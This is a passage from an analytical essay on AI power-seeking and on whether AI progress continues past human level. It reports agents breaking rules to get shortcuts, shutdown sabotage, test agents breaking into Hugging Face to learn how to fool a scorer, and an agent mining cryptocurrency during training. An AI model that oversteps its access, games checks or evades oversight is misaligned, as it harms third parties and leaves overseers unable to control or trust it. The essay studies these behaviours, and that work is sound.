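| **Forbidden** | Official route open | 4 |
| **Forbidden** | Official route open, task described as critical | 4 |
| **Forbidden** | Official route blocked | 37 |
| **Allowed** | Shortcut helps with the task | 17 |
| **Allowed** | Shortcut doesn't help with the task | 1 |

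Telling agents that the task was critical made no difference, but blocking the official route made them about nine times as likely to break the rules. A review of the 86 cases found that the agent was trying to complete its task in 83, and had tried the official route first in 74 of those. This is good evidence that agents overstep because doing so is useful, which fits the usefulness claim from the theory of instrumental convergence. It doesn't show that they plan against people, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning of that kind.

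### What prompts and test awareness do to the results

Researchers can get almost any rate of power-seeking by changing the instructions. When Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and ignore termination signals, the judge flagged all 40 runs. This shows that the judge recognises blatant power-seeking, but not that the model is inclined towards it. *PropensityBench* (2025) increases the pressure on agents in steps. One of its scales runs from authority over less than 5 per cent of an organisation to authority over 99.9 per cent. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that agents in that benchmark often chose dangerous tools under pressure.

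In earlier experiments, models frequently sabotaged their own shutdown. A later analysis traced much of this to ambiguous instructions, since the models had a task to finish and it wasn't clear which instruction took priority. Clearer instructions also help with shortcuts. In a follow-up that used the two Gemini models and blocked the official route, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4.

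A model may treat a far-fetched scenario as fiction and play the villain, which can make it look more dangerous than it is. If it recognizes a test, the usual worry is instead that it will behave better than it would at work. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used mundane tasks to reduce both problems. They found clear signs of test awareness in only 11 runs, and the agent took the shortcut in one of those. The true number of test-aware runs could be higher, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

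### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI initially reported that the agents did this to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then investigated with help from Redwood Research and came to a different view of the motive.

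The test measured hacking ability, and some of its tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce the answers the test required. But they believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify anyone who had cheated, so they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer.

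About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR judged that they aimed mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They knew the attack was outside their assignment. OpenAI had never set up the scoring check they feared, and they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

Along the way, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems, control of computing capacity that another company's customer was renting, and access to private data at Hugging Face. One agent coordinated hundreds of others and issued about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. These are all forms of power, and the agents pursued the same means even though they had many different tasks, much as instrumental convergence predicts.

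However, some of the agents behaved in ways that don't fit a desire to survive or accumulate things. They volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing, because the results would help the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part. The volunteering also complicates the idea that each agent cared only about its own task, since the volunteers gave up their own scores to help a group that was trying to cheat.

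At least one agent called the activity malicious and refused to participate. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* asked on LessWrong for that agent's name so that people could honour it.

The agents had read the research paper describing the test. Unusually, their test awareness made them behave worse, because of what they believed about the scorer. Role-play or a leading prompt cannot easily explain the attack, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face and the company they broke into was real.

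METR had only six days on site to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so it relied heavily on AI agents, which often made mistakes. It didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents it was investigating would have done something worse. Many of the most important ones also stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, before they had found a way to fool the scorer. We therefore don't know whether they would have given up their access once they had the scores they wanted, which is the most important question about their ambition.

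### Gathering power beyond any task

None of these tests or incidents clearly shows an AI accumulating power unrelated to a task. The closest known case comes from the training of ROME, an AI agent described in *Let It Flow* (2025). Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alarms about the training servers, and the agent's developers first suspected an outside attacker. They then matched the alarms to times when the agent was running code. The agent had probed the internal network, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, and used some of the processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency.

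Nobody had asked for any of this, and the developers state that the tasks didn't require it. Money helps with almost any goal, so an agent that mines cryptocurrency without being told to looks a lot like the ambitious AI in the theory. But the developers don't give the agent's reasons or say whether it ever tried to spend the money. The agent may have been trying out things that people do with servers, a few of which are criminal. The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect", a term that doesn't specify what goal the behaviour served. This is the developers' own description of events, and readers would need the agent's full records to tell ambition from aimless misuse.

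The last row of the shortcut table is some evidence against open-ended ambition. There, agents had permission to use the shortcut but didn't need it for the task. An agent that wanted extra credits or access for their own sake could have taken them without breaking a rule, but agents did this in only one of 210 runs. But the sums were small and the tasks were short, so even an agent with large, long-term plans might not have bothered.

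METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", which are groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR didn't think the agents could make such deployments hard to shut down, but it expected that to change quickly.

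80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that training rewards agents for solving problems by any means available, or for convincing people that they have. An agent stuck on a hard problem might therefore take extra computing power to solve it. That would be dangerous, but the agent would be overstepping to finish a task.

### Unambitious, or ambitious on a small scale

Someone who doubts that AIs are ambitious can point out that nearly all of this behaviour serves a task. Agents took more when they couldn't finish the task otherwise, and hardly ever when the extra was useless to them. If an AI like this were offered an equal share of the world's resources, it would have no reason to want more unless somebody gave it a job that needed more.

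The theory predicts power-seeking only as a means to a goal, so a system with a small task has reason to steal only a little. Taking a few hundred credits may be instrumental power-seeking when the goal is to balance a cloud budget. Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks, at up to 25 steps each, may have been too short for much power-seeking to appear.

Both readings fit what the agents did, but they imply different behaviour on larger tasks. The signs so far point to the more worrying one. Agents overstepped more on longer tasks and when the official route was blocked, and they took the most at Hugging Face, where some had days to work and many had an impossible task. An impossible task has much the same effect as an insatiable goal, because no amount of access completes it and an agent always has a reason to try one more system. Companies are also likely to give AIs tasks with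 no natural end, such as increasing profits.

The model matters as well as the task. When the official route to more credits was blocked, GLM-5.1 took another team's credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Training can evidently produce an agent that fails a task rather than break the rules, at least when the task is short. This is only modestly reassuring, because the agents in the Hugging Face test included GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, and OpenAI describes the model most involved as highly persistent.

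Researchers could test ambition more directly by letting an agent succeed at a long task and still have money and access it no longer needs. They could then see whether it gives them back, leaves them unused or seeks more.

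## Why AI progress might not stop at human level

How much an AI could gain by rejecting an equal share depends on how capable it is. I. J. Good expected AI to pass the best human experts. He reasoned that an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual task, would also be better at designing machines. Its successors would design even better ones, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

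Good's argument begins with a machine far more intelligent than people. It leaves out the step from a machine that merely equals them, but Good did comment on that step. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that doubling the cost would make it ultraintelligent, though he gave no calculation for this. He also predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, which is a reason for some caution about his guesses on the technology.

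### Chalmers's premises

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers divided the argument into three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as the average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

"Soon" means within decades. Chalmers adds that each premise assumes no obstacles, such as a war, an energy shortage or a decision not to go ahead.

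Chalmers's second premise is that AI progress will continue past human level, and his case for it depends on how people build the first human-level AI. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. If human-level AI comes from an extendible method, people will soon extend it to get AI above human level.

Some ways of making a human-level mind can't obviously be extended to make a more intelligent one. People already make human-level minds by having children, but Chalmers points out that getting better at conceiving them doesn't make them more intelligent. Genetic engineering might change that. Brain emulation, which copies a brain into software in fine detail, has a similar limitation, because once the copy behaves like the original, making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Researchers could still run the copy faster, alter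 it or study it to learn how thinking works, so Chalmers expects that even brain emulation would soon lead to an extendible method.

Machine learning, which produces today's leading AI systems, looks much easier to extend. Developers can improve the learning algorithm or give the same algorithm more to learn from.

Chalmers thinks the rest of the argument follows from the definition of "extendible", but there is a gap between his first premise, which concerns the average person, and his second, which concerns the most intelligent one. Improving an AI of average ability might produce one that is only slightly above average. In a later reply to critics, Chalmers wrote that "small finite extendibility is enough" for this step. That is true only if the most intelligent person is not far above the average. Otherwise the method has to keep working over many improvements.

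The third premise requires much stronger assumptions. Chalmers calls the main one the proportionality thesis: if one designer is more intelligent than another by some proportion, the systems it can design will be more intelligent by at least the same proportion. If each generation of AI were 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase would take 49 generations. But if the gains halved each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above where it started.

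A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks suggested a parody of Good's reasoning. If we could train a superteacher who was better than any existing teacher at all kinds of teaching, that person could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers suggests that we may not know how to train the first superteacher, that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and that human brains have limited capacity. AI designers are less constrained because they can build systems with more capacity, but the parody shows that Good's reasoning still needs evidence about how design ability grows. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom provides enough of this evidence.

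These doubts are about an intelligence explosion, but AI progress could continue past human level without one. If AI matched the best human experts and then improved by only another 21 per cent, it would still have passed them.

### Limits that come from biology

Progress might also stop at human level if people were already about as intelligent as anything can be. This is unlikely, because many of the limits on human intelligence come from having a body. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives several examples. Larger heads at birth would have killed more mothers. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection favours other traits unless intelligence is useful enough to make up for the energy it takes. Evolution also works by small changes, so it can get stuck on a design that no small change would improve. It fell short of the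 physical limit for speed too, since a peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour and rockets have flown about 150 times as fast.

Bostrom listed the corresponding advantages of machines in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and AI Impacts reprinted the passage as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

| | Human brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed of parts** | Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second | A processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second |
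| **Speed of signals** | Up to 120 metres a second | Up to 300 million metres a second |
| **Size** | Has to fit in a skull | Can fill a warehouse |
| **Working memory** | Four or five items at once | Can be much larger |
| **Endurance** | Tires after a few hours and declines after a few decades | Does neither |
| **Reproduction** | A child starts with none of its parents' knowledge | A copy starts with everything the original knew |

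Slow signals also limit how large a brain can usefully be. If two parts of a brain must exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds, they can be at most 60 centimetres apart. If the signals travelled at the speed of light, the parts could be 1,500 kilometres apart.

Greater size doesn't guarantee greater intelligence. Sperm whales have brains about five times the size of ours but haven't shown superhuman intelligence. A processor cycle also does much less than a neuron does each time it fires. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* by assuming that it takes a thousand transistor operations to match one neuron firing. On that assumption, a transistor that switches a billion times a second is still 10,000 times as fast as a neuron that fires 100 times a second, but nobody knows whether a thousand is the right number.

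The biological argument is therefore a good reason to think minds above human level are possible, but whether people can build them is an engineering question.

### Faster, more numerous or better

An AI could outperform people without thinking any better than they do. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his distinction between speed, numbers and quality. A fast system does what a person can do, but in less time. A large group of systems divides the work. A system that thinks better does things that people can't do in practice, much as people do things that other animals can't.

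Suppose an AI drafts contracts exactly as well as the average practising lawyer, but takes two minutes instead of two hours. A lawyer drafts four contracts in an eight-hour day, while the AI can work all 24 hours and draft 720. A thousand copies would therefore do the work of 180,000 lawyers, at the same quality.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, the guide to the next chapter, concluded that if quality of thought is the last thing in which AI catches up with people, AI will already be well ahead of them overall when it does. There might never be a period in which AI and human experts are equal. But this depends on the AI being cheap to run, since there might be very few copies if each one needed a whole data centre.

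Chalmers uses speed and the number of minds to answer critics who think human thought is close to the best possible. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did over five years in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so this requires a larger speed-up than the ten-millionfold difference between processors and neurons in Bostrom's list. But a much smaller speed-up would transform research. At a hundred times human speed, a team could do five years of thinking in 18 days.

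A faster AI couldn't do five years of cell experiments in 18 days, because the cells would still take as long to grow. Adding more researchers has limits too. *Superintelligence 5* notes that ten people looking for a fact online find it only a little sooner than one person does, whereas one person working ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time. In the discussion below the guide, a commenter reported an informal count in which the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed the way science is organised, while others thought earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. AI copies could avoid some problems of organisation by sharing memories and goals, but this wouldn't stop them from running out of easy discoveries.

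Some tasks also require quality. A hundred weak chess players who vote on every move will still lose to a grandmaster.

### How wide the human range is

The gap in Chalmers's second premise would hardly matter if the range of human intelligence were narrow, as many people who worry about AI believe it is. Grace (2015) rejects their argument in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*. They argue that the slowest and sharpest people have almost identical brains, so the difference between them must be tiny compared with the whole range of possible minds. They conclude that AI would cross the human range so quickly that it would be superhuman before anyone noticed it was nearly human.

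People often illustrate the possibility of AI surpassing humans with a scale of intelligence that runs from animals through the "village idiot" to Einstein and far beyond. The Center on Long-Term Risk's version puts rats at 100, chimpanzees at 350, the village idiot at 400, the average human at 500 and Einstein at 750. The numbers are only illustrative. The scale makes it easy to imagine minds above Einstein's, but the human range doesn't look narrow on it, since it covers 350 points, compared with 300 between rats and the village idiot.

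In an article for the research project AI Impacts, Grace objects that similar brains can differ greatly in performance because some are better examples of the same design. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike. Some do hundreds of miles per hour, while others barely move because of faults such as a broken fuel tank. Repairing one of these takes an afternoon because somebody has already done the design work, whereas getting from the first cars to a rocket car took about two centuries. Someone building a first car from scratch would therefore be wrong to conclude from the yard that it will do hundreds of miles per hour soon after it reaches two.

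Much of the variation in human intelligence could come from harmful mutations, which impair the brain much as a broken fuel tank impairs a vehicle. New mutations keep appearing as natural selection removes old ones, so people would vary in intelligence no matter how hard it was to design a better brain. We then couldn't use this variation to estimate how long AI will take to get from weak human performance to the best. Grace also points out that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, and that AI outperformed dead humans years ago but did not quickly go on to outperform living ones.

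This is a convincing reply to the argument from similar brains. It doesn't show that AI will cross the human range slowly, and Grace agrees that AI far beyond human ability is likely. When a reader asked whether computers might quickly become better examples of the same design, she answered that the leading AI is by definition the best anyone has made, so it has no broken part to repair. That seems less convincing now, because developers can get a much more capable system by training the same basic design for longer or on better data, which is closer to repairing a design than to inventing one. The time AI has spent between weak and expert performance, which the next section covers, is better evidence than the similarity of human brains.

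### Why progress might slow near human level

People write most of what language models learn from, grade many of their answers and do much of the research that improves them. Each of these could hold AI near human level. If people had nothing to do with how AI learns, human level would be an arbitrary place for progress to stop.

A language model first learns to predict text written by people. If it did so perfectly, it would write as people do and make the same mistakes. Likewise, a system that learned chess only by copying club players might seem bound to play like them.

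Even a model trained only to imitate people can outperform each of them, because it learns from many people at once. Suppose eleven experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 99 per cent of the time, so a model that learned to give the majority's answer would be more accurate than any of the experts. A model can also combine a chemist's knowledge with a physician's, which few individuals can do. Pooling doesn't correct mistakes that all the experts share, though, and it can't supply a discovery that nobody has made.

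An AI can get past those limits by learning from results instead of from people. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that it was superhuman within days. It won 100 games out of 100 against an earlier version, which had studied human games and was already superhuman. Self-play works well in Go because the rules determine who has won, but an AI that argued legal cases against itself would need a judge to decide the winner.

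Developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. If a grader can't distinguish an excellent legal argument from a good one, both get the same mark, and the marks don't teach the model the difference. The model may learn to write arguments that only look excellent.

Judging work is often easier than doing it, so AI can become somewhat better than the people who grade it. It can surpass them by much more when its work can be checked without relying on opinion. A computer can run a program to see whether it passes its tests and can check a formal proof line by line, and neither check requires the ability to write the program or find the proof. Trials can show whether a medicine works, although they take years. But for advice on foreign policy or raising a child, the results are slow and people disagree about what counts as success. The difficulty of judging work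 is the most persuasive reason to expect AI progress to slow near the level of the best human experts, and it applies to some kinds of work much more than others.

The remaining worry is that human researchers may not be clever enough to build something cleverer than themselves. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that doing so would require complete knowledge of how our own minds work. Chalmers replies that machine learning and artificial evolution can produce systems that work quite differently from us, so their makers don't need that knowledge. The best chess programs are evidence for his view, since they would beat the people who write them.

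AI could also take over AI research, as Good expected. It would have to be good at improving AI, but could still be bad at most other things. Chalmers notes that self-improvement could in principle begin with a system whose overall intelligence was far below the human level. A later section gives figures on how much AI research AI already does.

Progress could also stop because somebody decides to stop it. Chalmers considers this the most likely obstacle. When he discussed it with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that the United States would not prevent such AI, because a foreign power would then probably build it first. An AI that wanted to preserve its goals would also have a reason not to build a successor with different ones. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose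 its job, but he answers that such a machine could keep improving itself by acquiring new equipment. That would be no better for people hoping to live as its equals.

### Without a single scale

In all these arguments, intelligence is something a system can have more or less of. Many researchers doubt this. AI is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, and there may be no meaningful way to add up the results.

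The AGI Friday newsletter post *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* answers its title question by citing a satirical paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. The paper argues that no machine can be larger than a human, because largeness could mean height, weight or volume and nobody agrees on which. The argument is absurd because many machines are plainly larger than people, and different measures of size usually go together. A lorry, for example, is taller, longer and heavier than its driver. A kite string is longer than a person but much lighter, so it would be silly to argue about which is larger. Whether an AI could be called more intelligent than humans overall similarly depends on how closely its abilities go together.

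*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) argues that even humans are not generally intelligent, because evolution specialised us for tasks that helped our ancestors survive. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good only compared with other people, and it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. The paper also argues that a system with limited resources does better by specialising than by trying to learn everything. This is an objection to a single scale of intelligence, but it supports the claim that AI progress continues past human level on individual tasks. If the best human performance at a task mostly reflects what our ancestors needed, there is no reason to expect it to be close to the best possible.

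Chalmers shows how to restate his argument without a general measure of intelligence. The restated argument needs an ability, perhaps programming, that lets systems with more of it build systems with still more. Improving that ability must also improve others, such as scientific reasoning. Chalmers considers it an open question how strongly these abilities are connected, and the connections may differ between AI and humans. People who program brilliantly are usually good at mathematics too, but an AI that programs brilliantly might not be.

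The case for AI progress continuing past human level is strong for tasks where it is clearly possible to do better than the best human and results can be checked, but weaker where only human opinion can tell good work from bad. Success at one task is also limited evidence about another, so AI that surpasses every mathematician might still be a poor negotiator.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran helped develop the newsletter's argument but still disagrees with part of it. He expects even very advanced AI to do some things that look incredibly stupid and harm its own interests. It might learn to avoid situations where this happens, as people learn to turn on the light before entering a dark room, but any really large project would run into some of them. He doesn't find this very reassuring, and thinks it only means the danger will look stranger than people imagine.

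Some tasks matter much more than others for equality between humans and AI. An AI that was better than any human at finding security flaws, raising money and designing new AI would have a great deal of power, even if it couldn't fold a shirt. If AI improves at different rates on different tasks, it may never match humans at all of them at once. By the time it caught up with people at its worst task, it could have been ahead of them at most others for years.

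## What has happened in fields where AI reached human level

If AI progress continues past human level, AI should have kept improving in the fields where it has already matched the best human experts. The record in these fields also shows how long AI took to cross the human range, the span from a weak human performer to the best one.

### Chess and Go

AI Impacts (2020) estimated how long AI took to cross all or part of the human range in several fields.

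| Field | Starting level | Level reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chess** | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 years |
| **Go** | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the best human player, 2017 | More than 30 years |
| **StarCraft (a video game)** | Beginner | Strong professional | About 21 years |
| **Recognising objects in photographs** | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

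The chess figure relies on Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A beginner is rated about 800, and Magnus Carlsen set the human record of 2882 in 2014. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first complete chess program played at about 800 in 1957, though the evidence for that number is poor. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Winning one match doesn't show that a program is better overall, so AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902.

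Programs then kept improving, and by July 2020 the best was rated 3558. The top program's rating rose by an average of about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006 and about 47 points a year between 2006 and 2020, so progress in chess does not appear to have slowed once programs passed the best human players. With a 676-point lead over Carlsen's peak rating, the 2020 program should score about 98 out of 100 against him at his best, counting a draw as half a point. This estimate is rough because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing other programs.

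The best human players have also learned from the programs. Carlsen has called the program AlphaZero his "hero", and AI Impacts thinks the human record is probably higher than it would have been without chess AI.

Go programs took decades to become strong and then quickly surpassed the best human players. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first program to 1968 and finds that programs were better than beginners by 1987. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. Five months later DeepMind announced the self-taught AlphaGo Zero, which won 89 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten Ke Jie.

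These programs went beyond playing human moves more accurately. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes AlphaGo's Move 37, which went against centuries of conventional wisdom and gave human players new strategies to study. KataGo, a free Go program, has continued to improve. In *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, its developer, lightvector, reported a gain of about 75 Elo points from better search alone, using the same neural network. In the notes for a much later version, KataGo's developers wrote that it was "continuing to improve".

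The long crossing times support Grace's view that the human range can be wide, but they depend heavily on who counts as the weakest performer. Most chess beginners could play far better after a few years of practice, so the range would be narrower if it covered only people who had trained hard.

AI was roughly equal to the best human experts for much less time than it took to cross the whole range of human skill. In chess, this period lasted about nine years, from Deep Blue's win to Rybka's rating. In Go, a program that beat AlphaGo about nine times in ten was announced only five months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie.

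### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go AI that was already far stronger than any human. The program learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and could also check how that copy would respond to any position. Its training took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

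Even amateurs beat the adversary at Go, but it beats KataGo by luring it into a position where KataGo fails to save a large ring of its own stones from capture. Letting KataGo search much further ahead helped only a little. At ten million search steps per move, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of games.

Human experts can learn the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help. The trick also works on other programs, and *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five, including Leela Zero and FineArt. A flaw shared by several programs probably comes from something common to how people build or train them.

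KataGo's developer started adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that this training stopped the original adversary but not new ones. One new adversary used a bigger ring and won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched far more than it needs to for superhuman play.

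They also tried nine rounds of attack and defence, in which KataGo trained against each new adversary in turn. A fresh adversary then won 81 per cent of games against the final version, using less than 5 per cent of that version's computing. Switching to a different type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only its equal may never explore such odd positions.

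"Superhuman at Go" describes how a program does against ordinary opponents. The same program can lose to a person who knows its blind spot. Easwaran expects even very advanced AI to have stupid-looking failures of this kind.

Weaknesses like this may not help people hold their own against more capable AI. It took another AI to find this one, and people copied the attack afterwards. The attackers could also practise for as long as they liked against a copy that never changed. An AI that people were bargaining with might not give them that opportunity.

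### When the test has a top mark

Unlike most tests of AI, Elo ratings have no maximum, so they can show how far a program has surpassed people. If a schoolteacher and a professor of mathematics both score 100 per cent on a primary-school arithmetic test, their scores don't show who is better at mathematics or by how much.

A test's maximum score can also make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose a system's ability rises by the same amount each year, and the test converts ability into marks along an S-shaped curve. Its yearly scores might be 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98 per cent. The yearly gain falls from 23 points to 3, even though the system is improving as fast as ever. A system whose progress really was slowing could get the same scores, so the test alone can't distinguish the two cases.

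This problem affects the best-known tests of reasoning. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in 2025 that human testers averaged 60 per cent. In July 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent. That is well above the human average, but even a much better model could score at most 7.5 points higher.

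ARC-AGI-3, the next test in the series, uses games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's newer model scored 62.7 and 99.9 per cent with two different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one request to the next. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

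The harness can affect a model's score more than its reasoning effort does. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best score in the standard one. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect on GPT-5.6 Sol.

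ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models fairly with each other, and believes a future AI as general as a human should be able to solve the games with it. The second harness seems at least as fair for comparing models with people, because human players also remember what they were just thinking.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored far above the average human tester on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. Surpassing people on one reasoning test was a poor guide to performance on the other, though the next model closed most of the gap.

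Counting actions can measure improvement beyond a perfect score, because a player who has solved every game can still solve them in fewer actions. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for puzzle skill, and calculated the median number of actions for each level among those who finished. In the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI.

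This puts Astra above a typical person at these games. But the claim that AI progress continues past human level concerns the best human experts, and nobody has compared Astra's efficiency with that of the best few of the 500 players. ARC Prize also cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Mathematics has thousands of open problems, which no human expert has solved. An AI that solves one has done something new, and its score on these problems isn't limited by an answer key.

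The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of AI models on 68 of them. Some of the problems were open only because few people had tried them, so the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose ones he considered both difficult and important. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

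GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. It found a counterexample to one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247. Four other leading models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more, but the total computing cost passed $220,000.

The test is harder than ordinary mathematics because the proof must be written in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled an Erdős problem about distances between points, its written proof took 18 pages, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Astra's score of two may therefore understate how many of the problems it could solve on paper.

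The number of solutions then rose quickly. By 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, and many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. In January, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* had reported that AI succeeded in only 1 to 2 per cent of attempts on Erdős problems, mostly on the easier ones. These figures don't measure the same thing, since OpenAI chose which results to release, but the change in under a year is still large.

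First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems from several fields of mathematics, each of which people had already solved in at most 12 pages. The systems had 24 hours and no human help, and thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them. The best system solved nine and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, in each case two more than in the previous round. Astra's answers cost $36 in total, but they were often hard to read, and only four of the ten cited earlier work adequately.

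These results suggest that the best AI systems are close to specialist mathematicians at finding short proofs and have started to outperform them on some problems. Specialists have also failed to solve open problems, so a score of two out of 68 doesn't put Astra below human experts. But it shows that Astra wasn't far above them when Epoch AI ran the test.

### Persuasion

Being better than any human at changing people's minds would give an AI much more power than winning at chess. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Each person then chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for the proposal, and gave a new rating. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

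| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary people** | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| **Winners of a persuasion tournament** | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| **Professional canvassers** | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| **Elite debaters** | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| **The same debaters after coaching** | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The human groups in the table span five points, from ordinary people to coached champions, and AI scored about four points above the highest group. No individual persuader beat the AI by more than chance would explain.

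The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so some of the advantage may come from making more claims than people can check.

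In Bostrom's terms, this AI was superhuman in speed and about equal to the best human experts in quality. This is evidence of human-level quality in a field where AI has surpassed people overall. But equal quality offers people little protection, because nobody makes an AI write slowly outside an experiment.

AI also raised more money than professional canvassers in a separate experiment, where people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

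Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had vanished after about four and a half months. All the conversations were in text, so a good canvasser on a doorstep might do better against AI.

### Where AI has fallen short

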